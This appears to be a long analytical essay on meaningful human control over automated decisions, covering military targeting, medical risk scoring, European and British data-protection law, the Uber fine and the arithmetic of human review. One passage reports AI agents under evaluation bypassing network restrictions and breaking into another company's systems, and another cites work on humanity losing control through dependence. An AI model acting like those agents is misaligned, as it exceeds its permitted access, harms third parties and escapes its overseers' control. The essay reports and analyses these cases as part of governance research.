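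Phase 2 involves more deliberation than the attack does. Staff first study how an enemy system works and where it is vulnerable, which can take months for something like an oil refinery. They check that the intelligence is correct, then that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Advisers present the target to a board, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. All this may happen before anyone has chosen a weapon.

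In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof followed one mission to the end. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The briefing package contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at, a recommendation to use satellite-guided bombs, a weather forecast and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low if the crew takes certain precautions.

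The pilot then works through a shorter cycle of six steps:

1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, using coordinates already in the aircraft's computer.
2. **Fix.** This step is meant to confirm the target's identity. The pilot can't see the compound through the cloud, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target.
3. **Track.** The compound does not move, so there is little to track.
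4. **Target.** Lawyers, intelligence staff and the commander have already considered the law and the danger to civilians. The pilot only has to load the coordinates, and because the risk is low may not need to ask for permission again.
5. **Engage.** The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
6. **Assess.** The pilot reports what is visible, which may be very little, and other people may have to gather more information later.

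The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. The pilot therefore seems to fail Article 36's standard, which rules out merely pressing a button on a computer's instruction, even though this is a routine mission in a crewed aircraft with no autonomous weapon involved. One can reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it, and releases the bomb for that reason. Ekelhof thinks both readings are arguable, but that the dispute should focus on the military organisation instead of the pilot. The question is then whether the organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions, with many people each exercising part of that control at different times.

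Ekelhof's case shows how some militaries work, not that they work well. The cloud and rain also make the pilot's contribution unusually small. In dynamic targeting, commanders send a pilot against a target that they did not expect or had not found in time to plan for. The pilot may then know even less, sometimes not even the type of target, and the staff have had less time to compensate.

Control that people exercise in advance can also go out of date. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the insurgents may have left and local people may have started to return. Staff therefore have to keep checking targets after approving them. If they stop, a pilot above the clouds cannot see what has changed, and the people in the building are at risk however careful the original decision was.

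### Software that changes the list of targets

An institution can lose control of targeting even if it buys no autonomous weapons. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. By 2018, US military drones were recording so much video that analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data, and a single feed needed at least three technicians to watch and report on it. The military had set up Project Maven to have software find and label relevant activity in the footage.

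A program like Maven influences which targets reach the commander's board if it determines which tenth of the video an analyst watches, or labels a group of men as combatants. This is true even though it does not fire anything and a person still approves each target. For this reason, Ekelhof argued that the debate should move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. The two call for different rules, since a requirement that a human pull the trigger would not affect Maven.

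Other analysts of military operations have reached similar conclusions. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended combining safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* begins with an autonomous weapon killing six noncombatants, after which the public asks only about the operator. It also draws attention to the designers and the campaign planner who authorised such strikes in remote areas. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, mapped the decisions people take at strategic, operational and tactical levels and how these may influence one another.

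Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and would replace control with command. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues think people could direct increasingly autonomous machines in a similar way, whereas control suggests micromanagement. But mission command relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Unlike a lieutenant, a drone also can't face a court martial for misunderstanding the commander's purpose.

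### Three levels and a gap during operation

The researcher Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues proposed a framework, again with autonomous weapons in mind, for finding which part is missing when control is spread across an institution. The technical level concerns the machine, the socio-technical level concerns the people working with it, and the governance level concerns the institutions that supervise those people. Each of these three levels has requirements before, during and after use, which gives nine places to check.

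| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions assign roles and set the rules | No process found in the literature | A body reviews what happened and can impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Operators know the system's limits and set suitable restrictions | Operators understand what it is doing and can supervise it | Operators can explain its behaviour and their own |
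| Technical | The system accepts the right instructions | The system compares its results with its goals and corrects itself | Experts can examine the output and how it came about |

The empty cell matters because, if no outside body observes an operation, a later inquiry depends largely on what the people who ran it choose to report. The benefits agency might have the same gap. A committee approves the program, and auditors visit every two years, but between those dates nobody outside the office sees what the clerks and the program are doing.

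The levels also help distinguish three reasons why a bad decision may go unexplained. The machine may have kept no usable record. There may be a record that an expert could interpret but the operator can't. Or the operator could explain the decision, but no institution has the power to demand an explanation. Better software helps only with the first and perhaps the second. If an inquiry finds the third problem, which is a gap in governance, a clearer display won't fix it.

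### A pain patient whose account does not count

Control can fail even when there are people at every level, because nobody has to listen to those who know what is wrong. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) examined NarxCare, a system that American doctors and pharmacists consult before supplying opioid painkillers. It scores each patient's risk of addiction or drug abuse. The full list of factors is not public, but according to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, they include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. The last is meant to detect people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, but people in rural areas also travel a long way. One study found that 20 percent of the patients flagged for this kind of behaviour had cancer.

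In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining, because of her high score, without giving her a chance to explain. It later turned out that her pet's medication, listed in her record, had contributed to the score.

Doctors have the expertise and formal authority to disagree with NarxCare, but some have little real choice. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high NarxCare score risks legal liability and even the loss of a medical licence, while refusing is safe for the doctor. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, may contribute. But the pressure comes mainly from the law and from employers, so teaching doctors to be more sceptical would not remove it.

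Pozzi and Santoni de Sio explain the failure through "epistemic injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. In one form, prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve. In another, people cannot describe what is happening to them because their society has no concept for it, as with postnatal depression before doctors recognised it. Epistemic injustice matters for control because a system can't track reasons that never reach it.

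Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which patients' reasons get lost. Doctors may treat a patient as a source of data rather than as someone with something to tell them. Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in their ability to explain their illness. Others can explain it but keep quiet because they expect nobody to take them seriously. The evidence for these is uneven. In surveys, doctors have reported closing off conversations after seeing a worrying score, and refusing opioids to new patients unless the condition was acute and verifiable. It is plausible that patients silence themselves because of NarxCare, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly infer this.

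Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that power relations have to change so that patients and clinicians have real power over how such systems are designed, introduced and used. They give two main reasons. More accurate data would not be enough, because some of what a doctor needs to know, such as how a patient lives with the pain, can come only from the patient. Consultation would not be enough either, because designers can invite patients to a meeting, take what fits their own view of the problem and ignore the rest. The people who buy the system and write the liability rules determine whose word counts, and they can even define success. If they define it as a fall in prescriptions, the system counts as working whether patients recover, turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves.

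A hospital manager could rightly point out that opioids are dangerous and that some patients lie to get them. A system that believed every patient would also fail to track the relevant reasons. But these risks don't justify punishing only one kind of mistake. A modest reform would protect doctors who override a score and record a sensible reason. It would shift power from the people who set the rules to the doctor talking to the patient, without changing any software.

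### Being able to stop a system and being able to decide to

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. In the NarxCare case, a doctor has technical control, because a risk score is easy to ignore, but lacks the independence that institutional control requires.

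Institutional control needs technical control, because authority to stop a machine is useless if the machine cannot be stopped. But technical control can exist without institutional control. Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss an incident at the AI company OpenAI in 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, so for two months people who might have intervened lacked the information to see why they should.

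Their paper is mainly about companies that build the most advanced AI, but they want hospitals, banks and ministries to answer the same three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

The last question fits a benefits agency only loosely. It is more generally about whether there is still time to intervene. For the same reason, they want companies to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long outsiders take to check it.

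Answers have to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped anything should admit it. "Our ethics board reviews all deployments" falls short because it includes no name or date and doesn't show whether the board has ever changed a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops, because many stops might only mean that earlier checks were poor.

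They support their proposals with fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, but acknowledge that these are analogies and do not prove that the proposals would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they also develop tools for reviewing such decisions.

In a proposal published in 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, puts the burden of proof on the institution before it adopts an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

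Our benefits agency could not satisfy Green by promising that a clerk will check each recommendation. It might have to run a trial in which clerks handle files with known errors at normal working speed, and show how many errors they catch. If they catch few, the agency needs a different arrangement or no algorithm. The trial would take place before the agency has signed a contract and reorganised its staff, while it can still change its plans. However, the agency would probably design the trial itself, and good results from attentive volunteers might not show how well clerks in the same office will catch errors two years later.

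### Whether anyone answers for shared control

Suppose the F-16's bomb destroys a building that families have moved back into. The pilot trusted the briefing, the legal adviser relied on the intelligence, the analyst relied on the images that a program had selected, and the commander approved a target that every adviser had endorsed. All of these excuses may be true. If each person had only a little control, an inquiry may find that nobody had enough to deserve the blame.

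Organisations often escape this difficulty by blaming whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

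The benefits clerk is an obvious person to blame if a wrongful refusal reaches the newspapers, because the agency can point to the clerk's name on the approval.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead require a written record before each important decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning. An inquiry into the bombing could then ask the person responsible for rechecking targets why nobody had looked at the building that week. It would judge whether that person had dealt properly with the evidence available at the time, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

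Named owners make it harder to blame the pilot by default, but they may not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that some failures cannot be traced to any one decision, even with good records. An organisation can also name a senior person who lacks the power to refuse, and who then takes the blame for failures they had little control over. And people who fear for their careers choose whatever is easiest to defend. For example, some doctors who use NarxCare refuse patients who need a prescription because they are personally accountable for every one they write.

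### Good control for bad ends

A government that wanted to find and arrest its critics could meet almost every condition in this section. It could name an official for each decision, record objections, supervise the software closely and test the off switch every month, and it would then have excellent control of the system. The same problem arises less dramatically if a minister tells the benefits agency to cut spending and the agency tunes its program to refuse doubtful claims. The program does what the institution wants, but someone with a disability goes without money.

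It seems better to treat meaningful control and good purposes as separate, because an inspector could not check for control if it required a good purpose. Even when the purpose is bad, control helps in one respect, because we can identify whom to oppose.

An outside check can restrain an institution that has the wrong aims, provided the checker can enforce its judgment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare AI evaluators with bank supervisors. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor or withhold its pay, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally take away the bank's licence. An evaluator who can only publish a report has much less influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe outside checks that failed. American regulators let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but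 never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Those supervisors at least wanted what the public wanted: safe aircraft and solvent banks. An outside check does much less when the outsiders share the institution's bad aim. If the legislature ordered the cuts, a supervisor who enforces the law will confirm that the agency is doing what it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "There is no last checker, only the next one", and adding another supervisor above the first only moves the problem up a level.

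### Systems that an institution can no longer stop

The power to stop an AI system gives an institution little control if it cannot manage without the system. After using its program for ten years, the benefits agency might be in this position. The director has the legal authority to switch the program off, knows about a serious fault and does not fear dismissal. But the program makes about 19,000 decisions a week. The 50 reviewers work roughly 1,440 hours a week in total, so at half an hour per claim they could decide only about 2,900 by hand. Each week without the program would leave about 16,000 people waiting for an answer, so the director would probably leave it running and hope for a quick repair.

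Nobody at the agency decided to give up control. The agency didn't replace the staff who left, and each saving looked reasonable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a far more extreme version, in which delegation and institutional dependence gradually take away humanity's influence over its own future. They stress that the danger lies in losing decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement, rather than in delegation alone. The director still has the decision rights but no longer has an alternative to the system.

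Armies may be in a similar position. The American general in charge of Project Maven told Ekelhof that the supply of analysts would never match the demand. NATO has repeatedly found that it had overestimated its capacity and could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting an operation. If software fills that gap, a commander who distrusts the software during a war has to choose between using it and attacking far fewer targets. Some people would welcome fewer attacks, but the commander's superiors might not.

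The best protection is a fallback that people have tried. Without doing all the work by hand, the agency could continue every existing payment at its last rate until the program is repaired, use its reviewers for new claimants with no other income, and recover overpayments later. It could rehearse this for a day every few months while an outside observer records what goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop unless someone renewed it, so somebody would regularly have to ask whether the organisation still wants it.

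Rehearsals cost money, and managers will want to hold them on quiet days. A successful day without the program also doesn't prove that the agency could manage three months without it, by which time overpayments might be enormous and the remaining reviewers exhausted. Some systems may have no tolerable fallback. With those, an institution has to exercise most of its control before it comes to depend on the system, while it can still easily refuse to buy it.

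## How law decides whether a human reviewer's part was meaningful

Under European data protection law, a decision about someone is "solely automated" if no other person had a meaningful part in it. The organisation may then need special grounds for making the decision, and usually has to offer the affected person certain safeguards. These rules do not apply if someone did have a meaningful part, so organisations gain by claiming that a person was involved. The easiest way to support that claim is to have someone click "approve".

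This can reward the wrong firm. A lender that admits its software refuses loans has more duties than a competitor that runs the same software and pays someone to confirm the results. Both must follow the ordinary rules, such as keeping personal data accurate, but only the first lender's customers get the extra safeguards. Courts and regulators have responded by looking at what the reviewer actually did.

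### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting a job application will often have a similarly significant one. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually has neither.

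An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them, or the person has explicitly consented, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* explains. It must also protect the person's interests. If it relies on a contract or consent, this includes letting the person challenge the result and have a human intervene.

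Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have let an organisation escape the article with a single human click. Under their guidelines, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must also consider all the data relevant to the decision.

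In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered another way companies might avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank had the score but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have forced either company to give her a useful answer.

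The Court held that calculating the score can itself be a solely automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Article 22 therefore still applies to SCHUFA when a bank employee goes along with the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

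The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is an easy case, but many lenders also consider income, existing debts and an interview. The ruling also concerned two separate companies and a contract, so it is less clear how it applies within a government office. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority issued *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection. A member of parliament later asked whether the Court's interpretation was stricter than the authority's, according to a ministerial letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). These cases are hard to classify because selecting a claim for inspection does not refuse it, but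 the claimant may wait weeks for the money.

### Britain's new definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work.

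British organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because admitting it was automated now usually means extra work rather than a ban.

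The incentive to say that a person decides remains strong when decisions use sensitive information such as health data. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions that use such information unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A private insurer that scores people's medical histories might therefore much prefer to say that a person makes the decision.

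With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. This power could give organisations some certainty, but a government that wanted faster decisions could use it to declare that a minimal check is enough.

The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision by MI5, for example, counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. The opportunity is enough, even if nobody uses it. The review by the benefits clerk who approves everything without reading would pass this test, because the clerk could have rejected a decision.

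For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft in June, and a statutory code of practice is to follow. In its work on recruitment, published as *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applies a test that it describes as consistent with the draft. A person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved.

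The timing of a person's involvement affects whether it counts as meaningful. Specialists often help design a tool for scoring job applicants and choose its weights, but the ICO says that this alone is not meaningful involvement, because they finish long before anyone applies and cannot alter a specific outcome. That conflicts with the idea that institutions can control a system mainly through choices made in advance. Even if a program responded to all the right reasons, and a senior official understood it and answered for it, its decisions would still be solely automated in law.

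The difference is justified because designers can make a program accurate for most people, but the law also protects the applicant whose circumstances they didn't anticipate. Article 36 similarly insisted on human control over individual attacks.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority has published the most detailed account of what a reviewer needs. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and released the final guidance that July. The press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22 and lists the guidance's four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft explains each heading with examples and questions, and warns that it is not a checklist, because what matters varies from one process to another.

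**People.** Reviewers should be able to consider things that the algorithm can't. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer would quickly see that the worker had been to the dentist. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. If reviewers can't act on such information, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results and enough skill to make the decision themselves. If no one person has both, the draft suggests a team.

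The design of the screen can influence reviewers before they have read anything. A red risk score may suggest fraud where there is none, and what people see first tends to influence their later judgment. A score of 0.5 is little help to reviewers who don't know what it is based on or how other people scored. To stop the work becoming routine, organisations can mix in cases that the algorithm did not select, or ask reviewers to decide some cases without the algorithm's help.

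**Process.** Reviewers need time, though the draft sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. They also need authority they can use in practice. In one example, a manager sees at once that a poor-performance warning is attached to the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change it in the system. Fear can also keep reviewers from using their authority. When Polish job centres introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, staff learned that it recorded every correction. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, and they rarely corrected anything.

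The organisation must remain responsible for the result rather than leave it all to the reviewer. It should write down who intervenes and when, train those people, and test the arrangement before and after introducing it. The draft mentions an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept results uncritically.

Two parts of this advice conflict, because an organisation has to record reviewers' decisions to find out whether they ever disagree with the algorithm, but the Polish staff stopped disagreeing partly because the system recorded it. The authority recognises that monitoring can discourage reviewers and suggests that managers take care over how they conduct and explain it. A manager might, for instance, ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals as well as overrides, so that reviewers don't agree just to avoid scrutiny.

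The authority's list is more useful to an organisation setting up a review than to a court judging one. It contains dozens of questions but sets no threshold for how many bad answers turn a human decision into an automated one. A reviewer might have excellent training and full authority but only forty seconds per file. A court would probably have to ask whether the weakest of these conditions left the reviewer unable to change a wrong decision, since a reviewer who has no time to notice a mistake cannot use their authority to correct it.

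### Recruiters and the red candidates

The ICO has applied its test to more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. These tools typically analyse written applications or skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability. Most of the employers believed that the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

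In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated even though a person clicked the button.

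Two people who apply for the same job through the same software can therefore be in different legal positions. A person carefully reads the successful candidate's application, but not that of the rejected candidate, who has more reason to want a human review. An employer can't fix this by pointing to the manager's authority, training or hours spent on applications, because even if these are real, none of them went into the decision to reject this candidate.

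Employers can fairly object that a manager with 500 applications for one post has to choose which to read first, and would probably skim some of them even without software. The ICO's answer is that employers may either have somebody meaningfully consider every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. This seems right, and the second choice may often be the more honest one. Automated rejection is already common. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

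### The Uber fine

Uber's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the European Data Protection Board's official EU summary, describes how Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account when they flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, the systems deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that these were prohibited automated decisions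 and that Uber had also failed to tell drivers enough about them.

The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority did not have to decide how good a reviewer has to be. The deactivations were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take passengers or earn money. A short suspension was also enough to break the rule.

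Uber disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, published by Reuters, reports the company's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, and it equals roughly 1.85 percent of the 2025 total of about €44.5 billion. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber added that the authority had examined policies it "discontinued years ago", and that its current safeguards include human reviews and appeals.

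Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) identifies the permanent deactivations as the factual dispute an appeal would test. If Uber can show that employees looked at those cases, the court may have to decide whether the employees' part was meaningful. That decision would be far more informative about reviewers than the fine.

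In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on information requests made by drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. On that approach, the company has to prove that its reviewers did something, not just that it had reviewers.

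### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

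These duties apply to a high-risk system whether or not a person makes the final decision, so a firm can't avoid them by adding a reviewer. But Article 14 mainly concerns what the system lets a reviewer do. The benefits agency could buy a program with clear explanations and a prominent override button, then give its clerks twenty seconds per claim. The agency's decisions would still be solely automated under the GDPR, even if the manufacturer had complied fully with Article 14. The American directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap.

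Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Those amendments came from the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package, which would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, has moved more slowly. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) described it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have to agree to it.

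Under the proposal, Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would still be contract, law and consent. At present, one can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made the decision. Under the new text, the fact that an employee could have made the decision would not rule out leaving it to software alone.

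PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That is plausible, but Uber might still have lost. It would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers and that it provided the safeguards, and the finding about poor information would have been unaffected. The proposal also would not change what counts as a solely automated decision. Its main effect on human review would be to give companies less reason to pretend they have reviewers, much as the British reform has done.

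### What the benefits agency could prove

Suppose one of the agency's 50 reviewers must approve the program's decision on each claim before a letter goes out, and the agency says that its decisions are therefore not solely automated. A claimant disputes this. The agency produces records showing that reviewers changed 20,000 of last year's 1,000,000 decisions. The program got about 20,000 decisions wrong, so the reviewers appear to have done excellent work.

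The record doesn't show that the reviewers changed the right decisions. If they had reversed 20,000 decisions at random, the override rate would have been the same, but only about 400 of the reversals would have corrected errors. The other 19,600 would have made correct decisions wrong, leaving the agency with 39,200 wrong decisions at the end of the year, nearly twice as many as without review.

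A very low rate is just as hard to interpret, because careful and careless reviewers of an accurate program would leave the same record. The Dutch authority accordingly treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. Most of the criteria need other evidence:

| Criterion | What the override record shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer acts before the decision takes effect | This, if the record includes times | The times of approvals and letters |
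| The reviewer can change the result | That someone did so in the recorded cases | Written authority, and proof that managers did not later undo the changes |
| The reviewer is competent | Nothing | Results on test files that contain known errors |
| The reviewer considers the relevant information | Almost nothing | What the screen displayed, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long |
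| The reviewer has enough time | Nothing, unless it also covers approvals | Workload figures and observation of normal shifts |
| The reviewer can disagree without fear | Very little | Confidential interviews, and what happened to staff who often disagreed |
| The reviewer considered this claimant's case | Something only if the reviewer changed it | A reason that refers to the claimant's own circumstances |

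Time is probably the agency's weakest point. Its reviewers have 75,000 hours a year, or four and a half minutes per claim if they do nothing else. That may be plenty for a change of address but far too little for a disputed disability. The Dutch authority, too, suggests testing reviewers with planted errors. The agency could use such tests to learn which kinds of claim its reviewers can handle at that speed.

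Even good results would show only that reviewers generally catch mistakes, while the legal question is whether one of them meaningfully considered this claim. The ICO's red candidates show how easily the first can be true without the second. The agency could require a short written reason for every refusal, but a hurried clerk will soon learn to paste in the same sentence each time, and software can now write a different and quite convincing one for each claimant.

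## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

A clerk can satisfy every legal test of meaningful involvement and still make an agency's decisions worse. Reviewers miss some wrong outputs and also change some that were right. If the program is usually right, the errors reviewers add can matter more than the ones they miss, though most worry about human review concerns missed errors.

### Two rates and a break-even point

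Let e be the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review then reduces errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers correct 60 percent of the program's errors and wrongly overturn 5 percent of its correct decisions. The program makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year and 980,000 right ones, so the reviewers correct 12,000 errors and add 49,000. The agency ends the year with 57,000 wrong decisions instead of 20,000. If reviewers correct 60 percent of errors, review helps only if they overturn less than about 1.2 percent of correct decisions. Even if they caught every error, the limit would be about 2 percent. If the supplier improved the program until it made only 2,000 errors a year, the limit for the original reviewers would fall to about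 0.12 percent, because they would have far fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct decisions to overturn.

These reviewers override 61,000 decisions, or 6.1 percent. The override rate equals h × e + f × (1 − e), which is one equation with two unknowns, so the agency can't work out h or f from the rate alone. It can learn something from the rate if an independent audit has established how often the program is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than there are, so if they override more than 4 percent of decisions when only 2 percent are wrong, most of their overrides must reverse correct decisions.

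Psychologists call this kind of task signal detection, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the idea to people who oversee AI. Signal detection analysis distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence they want before they override (criterion). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For the agency's reviewers, d′ is about 1.9.

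The same reviewers could do better by overriding less often. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so if all mistakes are equally bad, reviewers should change a decision only when the evidence in the file is at least 49 times as likely if the decision is wrong as if it is right. On the usual statistical assumptions, h, the share of wrong decisions they correct, would then fall to about 14 percent, and f, the share of right decisions they overturn, to about 0.1 percent. They would correct about 2,700 errors and add about 1,300. This would remove only 7 percent of the program's errors, the most these reviewers could achieve without getting better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

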